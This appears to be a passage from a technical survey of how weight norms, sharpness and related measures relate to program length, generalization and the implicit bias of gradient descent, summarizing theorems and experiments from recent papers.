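Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one family of networks, the smallest weight norm and the length of the shortest program nearly determine each other. The networks are looped, meaning they apply the same layers repeatedly, and their working memory grows at each step, so they can carry out any computation that a computer program can. They also have constant precision, meaning every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies within a fixed range. Without that condition, a single weight with endless decimals could store unlimited information.

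For any p of at least 1, let ‖θ‖ₚᵖ be the sum of the absolute weights, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is the sum of squares that weight decay holds down. Then, among networks that compute f,

min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. Call the quantity on the left N. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so a network can't have more than N nonzero weights.

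The first half of the proof turns a network into a short program:

1. Delete every neuron that has no nonzero incoming weight. About N neurons are left at most, so no weight matrix needs more than about N rows or columns.
2. For each matrix, record how many nonzero weights each row has. This takes a number of bits proportional to N.
3. For each nonzero weight, record its column, which takes about log₂ N bits, and its value. The values together take a number of bits proportional to N.
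4. Add a simulator that runs any network from such a list. Its length is fixed.

The total is N·log₂ N bits plus a term proportional to N. K(f) cannot exceed this total, so N cannot be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The second half turns a program into a sparse network by storing information in the positions of the weights. A nonzero entry in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can be in any of a million positions, so its position alone encodes about 20 bits, even if its value is always δ. Musat encodes the shortest program for f, which is n bits long, as a pattern of about n/log₂ n nonzero entries in a square matrix. A small circuit then steps through the matrix row by row and copies its contents into the working memory, where a fixed interpreter runs the program. The circuit's size grows with the side length of the matrix, n/(log₂ n)², which is negligible next to the size of the stored pattern for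 large n.

Together the two halves bound N from above and below, so a quantity that engineers penalize for practical reasons has program length as its limit. The result is impressive because neither half includes simplicity or generalization as a goal.

Musat's construction approaches this limit slowly, though. For a program of 2²⁰ bits, about a million, K/log₂ K is roughly 52,000. The construction uses a 2,622 × 2,622 matrix at that size and needs about 387,000 nonzero entries, more than seven times as many. A better choice of matrix would narrow the gap, but even for a program of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, his formula is still 36% above the limit.

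A ratio that approaches 1 also gives only a coarse ranking of functions. If f has twice the Kolmogorov complexity of g and both are complex enough, f requires a larger norm than g. But if their complexities are 1,001,000 and 1,000,000 bits, the theorem doesn't determine which norm is larger.

### Circuits and Boolean formulas

Two other results connect norms with computation in networks that do not loop. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) compares ResNets, in which each layer adds its result to its input, with circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit can only approximate a function of real numbers, so Jacot asks how many gates it takes to get within an error of ε. When γ is greater than 2, the functions for which this number grows no faster than ε^(−γ) form a nearly convex set, in the sense that the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant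 times the sum of their complexities. Convexity matters because convex problems are usually much easier to optimize, whereas no known method for finding the smallest circuit does much better than brute force.

Unlike the ordinary weight norm, Jacot's norm in its simplest form multiplies each absolute weight by how strongly the output responds to it, then adds up the results. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change this sum, since a weight that becomes 10 times larger has a tenth of the influence. He bounds a more complicated, rigorous version above and below in terms of circuit size, but the bounds don't quite meet. Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so if the best circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing the norm guarantees only a circuit with about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only for functions whose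 intermediate steps are very irregular.

Jacot's bounds also contain a term for smoothness. A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, takes very few gates to compute, but the norm penalizes it because it isn't smooth. The norm therefore combines circuit size and smoothness in a single number, though he describes them as essentially "orthogonal" in high dimensions, and one cannot tell from a high value which of them is responsible.

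Weight norms match a measure of complexity most exactly for small logical functions. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) matches two-layer networks one-to-one with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are ORs of ANDs. First-layer weights can be −1, 0 or 1. A hidden neuron with weights 1 and −1 on inputs a and b fires exactly when "a and not b" is true, and the output neuron fires when any hidden neuron does. "Exactly one of a and b" becomes "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", which mentions inputs four times and so uses four nonzero first-layer weights. The smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights needed to compute a function therefore equals the length of its shortest DNF formula, counted in mentions of inputs, without any limit or unknown constant.

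Mingard (2025), in the thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, shows that weight decay in this setting multiplies the probability of learning a function by roughly e^(−λK), where K is the length of the shortest formula and λ is the strength of the decay. The experiments used seven inputs and a random search over weights instead of gradient descent. Many of the targets were parities, which are 1 when an odd number of the chosen inputs are 1. Weight decay improved test accuracy for parities of up to four inputs, and for the four-input parity the search found exactly the eight clauses of the shortest formula. Without weight decay, the search never beat chance on parities of six or seven inputs.

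Parity also shows how much the meaning of a minimum norm depends on the architecture. The parity of seven inputs needs a DNF formula of length 448, the longest of any seven-input function. But a program can compute parity by reading the inputs one at a time and tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A looped network can do this with a fixed number of weights, however many inputs there are. Minimum norm therefore rates parity as highly complex for one architecture and among the simpler functions for the other.

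### From the smallest network to a trained one

All of these theorems describe the best network for a function, and training may return a different one. Only the first half of Musat's proof carries over to trained networks. It applies to any network, so a small norm guarantees a fairly short program. From this he derives an error bound: with high probability, a network that fits all n training examples errs on new ones at a rate of at most about N·log₂ N/n, plus a term proportional to N/n, regardless of how many weights it has in total. A large norm doesn't imply a complicated function, because the network may compute a simple one wastefully, with neurons that cancel each other out.

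Musat also proves that weight decay of the right strength would compress the training data almost as well as the best possible program, provided that training reached the global minimum of the penalized loss. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, give a reason to doubt that training would reach it. They designed a different penalty for transformers, based on the length of a description of the weights, and proved that penalties of this type can approach the best possible compression as the networks grow. On an algorithmic task, their penalty favoured a highly compressible network that they had built by hand and that generalized well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such a solution. Whether ordinary gradient descent tends to minimize any norm is a separate question that depends on the optimiser and the architecture.

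One way to try to avoid the problem is to replace the minimum with a probability. A penalty on squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior, which makes small weights more likely than large ones. Musat doubts that weights drawn from this prior compute each function with a probability close to 2^(−K(f)), as in the universal prior behind Solomonoff induction, even if small norms go with short programs. He considers ever larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network drawn never produces any output. The universal prior, by contrast, gives every finite program a fixed positive probability.

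Setting the probability of each function directly to β^(−N), for some constant β, also fails. The number of functions with a norm of about N grows roughly as N^N, which is faster than β^(−N) shrinks for any β, so the probabilities add up to infinity. Musat calls these investigations preliminary and leaves open whether the priors with many nonzero weights might still favour short programs in some other way. *Proof idea*, an online post presented as an early-stage sketch, instead proposes that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks amounts to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory.

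Mingard checked the prior of small Boolean networks by sampling 100 million random networks with four inputs. Functions with shorter formulas were far more probable overall, but functions with equally long formulas could differ greatly in probability. Parities, for example, were much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length.

The minimum norm depends only on the neurons a function needs, while P(f) also depends on the other neurons in the network. For example, "at least one of the four inputs is 1" and "exactly one of a and b is 1" both have shortest formulas of length four. A random hidden neuron spoils the first function only if it fires when all the inputs are 0 (a probability of about 19%). It spoils the second unless its weights on a and b have opposite signs or all its weights are zero (a probability of about 77% that it spoils the function). In a network with eight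 hidden neurons, the chance that none spoils the function is 19% for the first and about 1 in 109,000 for the second.

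## Tests of many measures on trained networks

Researchers test a measure by training many networks under different settings and checking whether those with lower scores have smaller generalization gaps. Sharpness did better than norms in the first large test, but later tests found serious problems with both.

### Sharpness

Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights are perturbed, and a minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) identifies two assumptions behind the usual argument that sharpness matters. The first is that flat minima generalize better, and the second is that gradient descent tends to find minima with large volumes, which correspond to flat ones.

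Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, distinguish two main versions. Average-case sharpness is

S = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w)

where L is the training loss, w is the list of weights, and δ is random noise with standard deviation ρ in each weight. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a distance ρ of w. If ρ is tiny and w is at a minimum, both depend only on the curvature of the loss there, with the average case adding up the curvatures in all directions and the worst case taking the largest. At a larger ρ, the shape of the loss further away matters too.

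Rescaling causes the same problem for sharpness as for the parameter norm. Suppose a network computes uvx from an input x, and its loss is (uv − 1)². The weights u = v = 1 and the weights u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same function and zero loss. Adding random noise with standard deviation ρ = 0.1 to each weight raises the loss by 0.02 on average in the first network and by 1.00 in the second. Weight-adjusted sharpness, usually called adaptive sharpness, makes the noise in each weight proportional to that weight's size. In the second network, the noise then has a standard deviation of 1 for the weight of 10 and 0.01 for the weight of 0.1, and the average rise is 0.02 for both networks.

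### Correlation and cause

Researchers usually test a measure with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. For every pair of trained networks, they check whether the network with the higher score also has the larger generalization gap. τ is the share of pairs where it does minus the share where it does not, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.4 means the measure ranks 70% of pairs correctly.

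A measure can get a high τ without explaining why networks generalize. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) imagine a measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly but is otherwise random. It would reach a τ of 0.36 on their networks, because depth affects the generalization gap. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth or learning rate), and averaged the results over all hyperparameters. The imaginary measure scores only 0.11 on this average.

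*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives another example. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary defined by a vector w, and it picks the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If the classes lie close together, w has to be long. Its length appears in a valid error bound and may predict the error well. But doubling w after training changes neither the boundary nor the predictions, so the length can't be a cause of the error. The length is a by-product of the data and the training rule, and it may stop predicting the error if the rule changes.

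### The 2019 comparison

Jiang and colleagues tested about 40 measures on small convolutional networks. They varied seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They used three values of each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10. With repeats and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training every network at the same low loss, since otherwise the training loss alone could have predicted much of the gap between training and test performance.

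| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ, one hyperparameter at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weight-adjusted worst-case sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 |

A PAC-Bayes bound puts an upper limit on the error of a network with random noise added to its weights. The version in the table is low when the network tolerates a lot of noise relative to the size of its weights, so it roughly measures average-case sharpness. For all the sharpness measures, Jiang and colleagues looked for the largest perturbation that kept the training error at or below 10%.

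The spectral bound ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order. It did worst when only depth changed, with a τ of −0.91. Deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps in this experiment, but each extra layer adds another factor to the product of norms. The spectral product had done well in the AlexNet test by Bartlett and colleagues, but they used a single architecture, so differences in depth couldn't affect the result.

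Weight-adjusted sharpness had a positive correlation for all seven hyperparameters. Its one-at-a-time average was higher than the 0.49 scored by a ranking based on the true gaps plus a small amount of random noise. In 2019, sharpness therefore looked like the most promising single measure.

### Judging by the worst case

A measure that always predicts the effect of the learning rate correctly and always gets the effect of depth backwards may still have a respectable average score. Dziugaite and colleagues argued that a theory should work across its whole range, and judged 24 measures by their worst results. They compared pairs of settings that differed in only one respect, trained ten networks under each setting, and counted how often each measure wrongly predicted the direction of the change in the generalization gap. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings.

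This standard is severe because a measure fails if it gets even one comparison among hundreds badly wrong. The results for each hyperparameter are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, though in small networks some products of layer norms rose with more data while the generalization gap shrank. Most measures failed to predict the effect of changing depth, though a few PAC-Bayes measures did better in some comparisons. Width was hard to test because it barely affected the gap. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise between runs.

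### Sharpness in larger models

The early evidence for sharpness came mostly from small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested weight-adjusted sharpness on 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The transformers' test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, and the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. The correlation never exceeded 0.04 across 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds. Among 72 versions of the image model CLIP, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches.

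They then returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 ResNets. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), flatter ones had lower test error. Across all the networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another. Sharpness did track the learning rate, with higher rates giving flatter minima. A higher learning rate often helps when training from scratch, but in fine-tuning it can destroy useful features the model already has. This would explain why flatter minima generalize better in some experiments and worse in others.

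Their simplest example suggests that no version of sharpness suits all data. It uses a linear model in which each input's coefficient is the product of two weights, and compares the coefficients (2, 0, 0, 0) with (1, 1, 1, 1). For very small, suitably scaled perturbations, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 2 for the first model and 4 for the second. Worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest absolute coefficient, which is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The first model is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second by the worst-case measure. Average-case sharpness is the better guide if the true function depends on only a few inputs, and worst-case sharpness is better if it depends on all of them about equally.

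Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found a similar reversal using sharpness measures that don't change when layers are rescaled. Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or sharpness-aware minimization (an optimiser designed to find flat minima) often had sharper minima and generalized better than networks trained without them. Among networks trained without any of these, those with flatter minima tended to have smaller generalization gaps. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects the function being learned. In their synthetic tasks, networks with tighter boundaries between classes had sharper minima even when they generalized perfectly.

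### Why no bound is tight for every task

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They ask whether such a bound can exist in the overparameterised setting, where there are too few examples for any algorithm to do well on every task.

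The earlier example of a network trained on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs shows why it can't. If the function h the network learns is the true one, its error is 0. If the truth is a typical alternative that fits the same training labels, h is wrong on 25% of all inputs. An error estimate calculated only from h and the training data is the same in both cases, so it must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove the same limit of one eighth for any network that can produce every labeling of some large set of inputs at least twice the size of the training set. They also show that these failures occur for a large share of combinations of algorithm and data.

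A bound that also takes account of the training algorithm has a related problem. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm favours certain parities and returns one of them whenever it fits the data. The error is 0 if that parity is the true function, but 50% if the true function is a parity outside the favoured set that fits the same examples. The data and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so any estimate based on them is off by at least 25 percentage points in one case. An algorithm that learns its favoured functions well therefore cannot have a bound that is tight for all data.

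So no number can pass the strong test for scoring trained networks on every possible task. A number could still pass on the tasks people care about, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound say which data or algorithms it is meant for. A loose bound can still rank networks correctly, and Gastpar and colleagues accept that others may reasonably consider uniform tightness unimportant.

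### Small changes in training

*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) provides the most direct recent evidence on ordinary image data. It defines a measure as fragile if small changes in training that barely affect a network's performance can greatly change the measure's value or trend.

Their main example is the path norm, which had been the best of the norms in 2019. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With SGD plus momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started above 100,000 and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error hardly differed between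 the three setups.

The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted all their training data, drifting down under SGD and up under Adam. When Zhang and Louis made the task harder by replacing some labels with random ones, the path norm rose or fell depending on the learning rate.

Two networks with the same test error can still compute different functions, so the path norm may have been detecting a real difference. Another experiment by Zhang and Louis avoids this objection. In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the function unchanged. For these networks, they proved that training with an exponentially increasing learning rate and a matching weight decay schedule gives exactly the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with larger weights. When they increased the learning rate's growth factor, the path norm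 and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while the test error barely changed.

To compare measures on one scale, the researchers paired runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other and calculated the typical ratio between each measure's scores for the two runs. The runs covered two datasets, three architectures, two optimisers and seven learning rates.

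| Measure | Typical ratio between runs with similar error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Weight-adjusted PAC-Bayes measure | 1.09 |
| Original PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

The last figure is so large because differences between layers multiply. If each of 50 layers has three times the spectral norm, the product is more than 10²³ times as large. A measure can have a ratio near 1 and still be poor. The number of parameters, for example, is perfectly stable because it depends only on the architecture, but it was negatively correlated with the gap in the 2019 comparison.

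The original PAC-Bayes measure is less fragile than the path norm, but for a fixed architecture and training recipe it gave nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The true errors on these datasets are far apart and fall at different rates as the training set grows, so the measure leaves out much of what determines generalization.

Even a tight bound can be uninformative. Zhang and Louis examined a 2022 compression bound, one of the tightest available, which adds a penalty for description length to the training error of a compressed network. The penalty barely changed with the amount of data, and the bound came close to the true error mainly because the compressed network's training error was already high.

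### A bound from the marginal likelihood

One number did pass their tests. It comes from the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that randomly drawn weights give a function that fits the training set S:

P(S) = sum of P(f) over all functions f that fit S

If an architecture gives a lot of its prior probability to functions that fit the data, P(S) is high. For labels with two classes, suppose we draw a function at random from those that fit, with probabilities proportional to P(f). Then its error ε on new data satisfies

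−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the allowed chance of an unlucky training set, and γ is the allowed chance of an unlucky draw. Take n = 10,000 and set δ and γ to 0.05. If the architecture made every labeling equally likely, P(S) would be 2^(−10,000) and the bound would be 50%, no better than guessing. If P(S) is 2^(−1,000), the bound falls to 6.8%.

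Nobody can measure such small probabilities by drawing random networks. Zhang and Louis instead approximate P(S) with a Gaussian process, in which the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. This is possible because networks with random weights approach this behaviour as their layers become very wide.

The resulting bound rose smoothly with the fraction of corrupted labels. It ranked the three image datasets correctly by difficulty and followed the different rates at which their errors fell with more data. For technical reasons, the bound used two-class versions of the datasets, so it is not strictly comparable with the PAC-Bayes measure.

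They also tested the bound by shuffling the pixels of MNIST images. A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so applying the same shuffle to every image should make no difference. Its test error stayed at about 3%, and the bound stayed at 14.2%. Shuffling the training and test images independently destroyed the useful information, and the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53%. For a ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels, even the shared shuffle made the task harder. Its error rose from around 2% to around 5%, and the bound from 10% to 17%. The bound is several times higher than the error on the easier tasks, but it rose whenever the error rose and stayed the same when the error did.

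Unlike the other measures in this comparison, the marginal likelihood is calculated for an architecture and a dataset together, so it is the same for every network of that architecture that fits the dataset, however the network was trained. It therefore cannot help anyone choose between two such networks. It also takes no account of the optimiser, so it could not have predicted the effect of replacing SGD with Adam in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Das and colleagues.

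The Gaussian-process approximation also leaves out feature learning, in which a network adapts its internal representations to the task. On the datasets that Zhang and Louis used, Gaussian processes predict about as well as trained networks, so the tests favoured the bound. The bound may do worse where feature learning matters more or where training relies on heavy data augmentation. Its guarantee applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, which may differ from the one that gradient descent finds.

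### Should a measure depend on the optimiser?

Some researchers think a good measure should change with the optimiser. A measure that is unaffected by the optimiser, learning rate and batch size may miss real differences between training recipes, which engineers often want to know about.

Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond when a change of optimiser alters the learned function, and they think it should then move with the test error. They object to measures that vary widely when the predictions and the test error stay essentially the same.

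By that standard, their preferred bound is only half satisfactory, because it does not change in either case. They describe the bound as a calibration tool, not an oracle, and propose repeating the tests in settings where the Gaussian-process approximation is likely to be poor. If the bound stops tracking the error there but some rescaling-invariant measure of the trained weights still tracks it, that would be evidence that the trained weights contain information about generalization that the architecture's prior does not.

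## Whether any norm describes what gradient descent prefers

A norm that predicts generalization poorly might still describe which solution training reaches. Implicit regularisation is the tendency of the training algorithm itself to favour some fitting solutions over others. Much of the theory about it is an attempt to find a function R of the weights such that gradient descent always ends at the fitting solution with the lowest R. If we knew R, we could work out, without training a network, what it would learn. For linear models R is a norm, but the search fails for models only slightly more complicated.

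### Where a norm works

Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit. The gradient always points along the input, so gradient descent from zero visits only multiples of (1, 2) and converges to the weights (1, 2). These have the smallest Euclidean norm of all the fitting weights, because the line of solutions is perpendicular to the input. The same holds for least squares with any number of examples if training starts from zero. From another starting point, gradient descent converges to the solution nearest that point.

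The norm that gradient descent minimizes depends on how the weights enter the model. According to a comparison in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if each coefficient is the square of a trainable weight, gradient descent from near zero favours the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of coefficients. In the example, that solution is (0, 2.5), with a sum of 2.5, while (1, 2) has a sum of 3. The learned functions differ even though the optimiser and the data are the same in both cases.

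Classification needs a different criterion because the usual loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights grow forever, and only their direction affects the labels. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, the direction of its weights converges to the one with the largest margin relative to the length of the weight vector. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the examples with the smallest margins end up determining the direction.

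This convergence is very slow. For almost every dataset, the distance from the limiting direction shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the distance.

Changing the optimizer can also change the norm. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, maximizes the margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the only training input is (2, 1), with a positive label, gradient descent converges to the direction (2, 1) and coordinate descent to (1, 0). The first classifier labels the new input (−1, 3) positive, and the second labels it negative. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam changes the bias too.

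### A weaker guarantee for deep networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the margin result to networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The normalized margin for these networks is the smallest margin on the training set divided by the L-th power of the parameter norm.

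Their main theorem for ReLU networks concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training label is right, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to every training margin being at least 1

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions that any optimum must satisfy, but it may not be an optimum, just as a flat point on a curve may not be its lowest point.

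The difference can be large. For example, a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden neurons might be trained on the inputs (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25), both labelled positive. If the first neuron's incoming weights start out pointing straight up and the second's straight down, the second neuron outputs 0 on both examples, so it gets no gradient and never changes, while the first grows without limit. The first neuron needs a squared parameter norm of 8 to give both examples a margin of 1. Two neurons that each handled one example would need a total of only 3.9.

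*On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) proves that gradient flow from random initial weights can, with positive probability, fail to maximize the margin, and that its limit may not even be a local optimum. In fully connected linear networks, however, gradient flow always reaches the global optimum.

Newer results cover more networks and optimisers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves convergence to a KKT point for some networks with residual connections, under a stronger assumption about how well the network separates the classes. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margins under two optimisers that engineers use in practice. A KKT guarantee doesn't identify a single solution, because the same problem can have many KKT points.

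### A matrix that defeats every norm

With squared loss, a network can fit its data with finite weights, so it again makes sense to ask which solution has the smallest norm. Researchers often study this through matrix completion, where the known entries of a matrix are the training data and the missing entries are the test data. The network is a product of trainable matrices, W = W_L × … × W₁, and gradient descent adjusts the factors until the product matches the known entries.

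In matrix factorization, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to produce matrices of low rank, meaning that few of their rows are independent. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions). In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) found that extra layers strengthen the tendency towards low rank, and they questioned whether simple norms could account for it.

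Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, address this question using a 2 × 2 matrix with top row (x, 1) and bottom row (1, 0), where x is missing. The completed matrix has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1 for any value of x.

Suppose the product of the initial weights has a positive determinant. As a singular value approaches zero, its rate of change also shrinks towards zero, so it never reaches zero and the determinant can't change sign. The network can therefore approach a perfect fit but never reach one. If its matrix has rows (x, a) and (b, c), then xc must be greater than ab. As a and b approach 1 and c approaches 0, the size of x must grow without bound. When c is 0.01, x is above about 100.

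| Missing entry x | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.20 | 10.10 | 10.10 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 100.01 | 100.01 | 1.001 |

The three norms in the table are smallest when x is 0 (the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries). Some other norms are smallest at other values of x, but Razin and Cohen prove that keeping any norm close to its minimum keeps x within a bounded interval. Training therefore drives every norm of the product matrix towards infinity as the loss goes to zero.

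The factorization causes this. If gradient descent adjusted the four entries directly, the missing entry would get no gradient and stay at its starting value, near 0. Both models can represent every 2 × 2 matrix.

The theorem requires gradient flow, at least two layers, and hidden layers wide enough to represent any matrix. The layers must also be balanced at initialization, meaning that W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} = W_lW_lᵀ for each neighbouring pair. Finally, the theorem applies only when the determinant starts positive, which happens with probability one half under common random initializations.

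Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two layers whose product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, most clearly with three or more layers.

The conflict does not depend on the infinite entry or on the observed corner entry being exactly 0. If the corner entry is 0.01 instead, a perfect completion has determinant 0.01x − 1. A network that starts with a positive determinant and converges to a perfect fit must therefore end with x at 100 or more, whereas the completion with the smallest nuclear norm has x = 0.01.

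### Rank as the replacement

Razin and Cohen suggest that gradient descent on these models is better described as minimizing rank. Every completion of their matrix has rank 2, so they use effective rank, which varies continuously. If ρᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ)

The effective rank of a matrix with two singular values is 2 when they are equal and approaches 1 as one comes to dominate. In their example, the effective rank falls towards its lowest possible value while every norm grows.

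The training dynamics make a preference for low rank plausible. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) describes gradient descent from near-zero weights as a greedy process. Singular values grow slowly while they are small and then quickly, so they tend to become large one at a time, and training stops once the network fits the data.

But rank doesn't always predict the outcome either, as Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) showed in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*. One of their examples is a 3 × 3 matrix with 1, 3, 3 and 9 in the corners, 5 in the centre and the other four entries missing. It has a rank-1 completion, for example with vᵢvⱼ in row i and column j, where v = (1, √5, 3). Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a rank-2 completion instead.

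This happens because the centre shares no row or column with the corners. Training splits into two separate problems, and the network fits the corners first and the centre later, adding a singular value for each. The learned completion has the minimum nuclear norm, 15, but so does the rank-1 completion above. The old conjecture therefore holds for this matrix but does not determine which completion the network learns.

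When shared rows and columns linked all the known entries, the networks in these experiments consistently found a completion of the lowest rank. In one such case, several completions had the lowest rank, and the networks found one that did not have the smallest nuclear norm. When the known entries were disconnected, the networks generally minimized neither rank nor nuclear norm. The scale of the initial weights also mattered. For a 4 × 4 matrix with one missing entry and a lowest possible rank of 3, larger initial weights almost always led to rank 4.

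Effective rank also has no term for depth. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) reports simulations in which deeper networks produced more concentrated outcomes. A measure based on volume captured this change, but effective rank could not.

The rank account also doesn't extend easily to nonlinear networks. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) proved that gradient flow on ReLU networks may fail to minimize the rank of the weight matrices, even approximately, for most datasets of two examples. They also proved that sufficiently deep ReLU networks do favour low rank in several settings. Nearly all of this theory is about gradient descent or gradient flow. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) addresses this gap by comparing the solutions that different optimisers reach at the same training loss.

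### One ReLU neuron

Rank and norms are only two kinds of R. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) ruled out every informative R for a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x), trained by gradient flow from zero.

The training set has three examples with three inputs each. The input (3, −1, 0) has target 16, (4, 2, 0) has target 18, and (0, γ, γ) has target 0, where γ can vary. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples for any s of 0 or less, and s = 0 gives the smallest norm. Gradient flow ends at s = 0 when γ is 0, but at about −0.04 when γ is 1 and about −0.21 when γ is 5.

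The difference arises early in training. The first two examples initially push the second weight up, so the neuron gives a positive output on the third example. Since the target there is 0, training pushes the third weight down. Later the second weight turns negative and the neuron stops responding to the third example, so nothing moves the third weight back.

Suppose some R described all of these outcomes. The learned weights for each γ also fit the data for every other γ, so R would have to be equal at all of them. Rotating the inputs rotates the learned weights, and scaling the targets scales them. By combining these rotations and scalings, Vardi and Shamir show that R must be constant over all nonzero weights, so minimizing R can't favor some of them over others.

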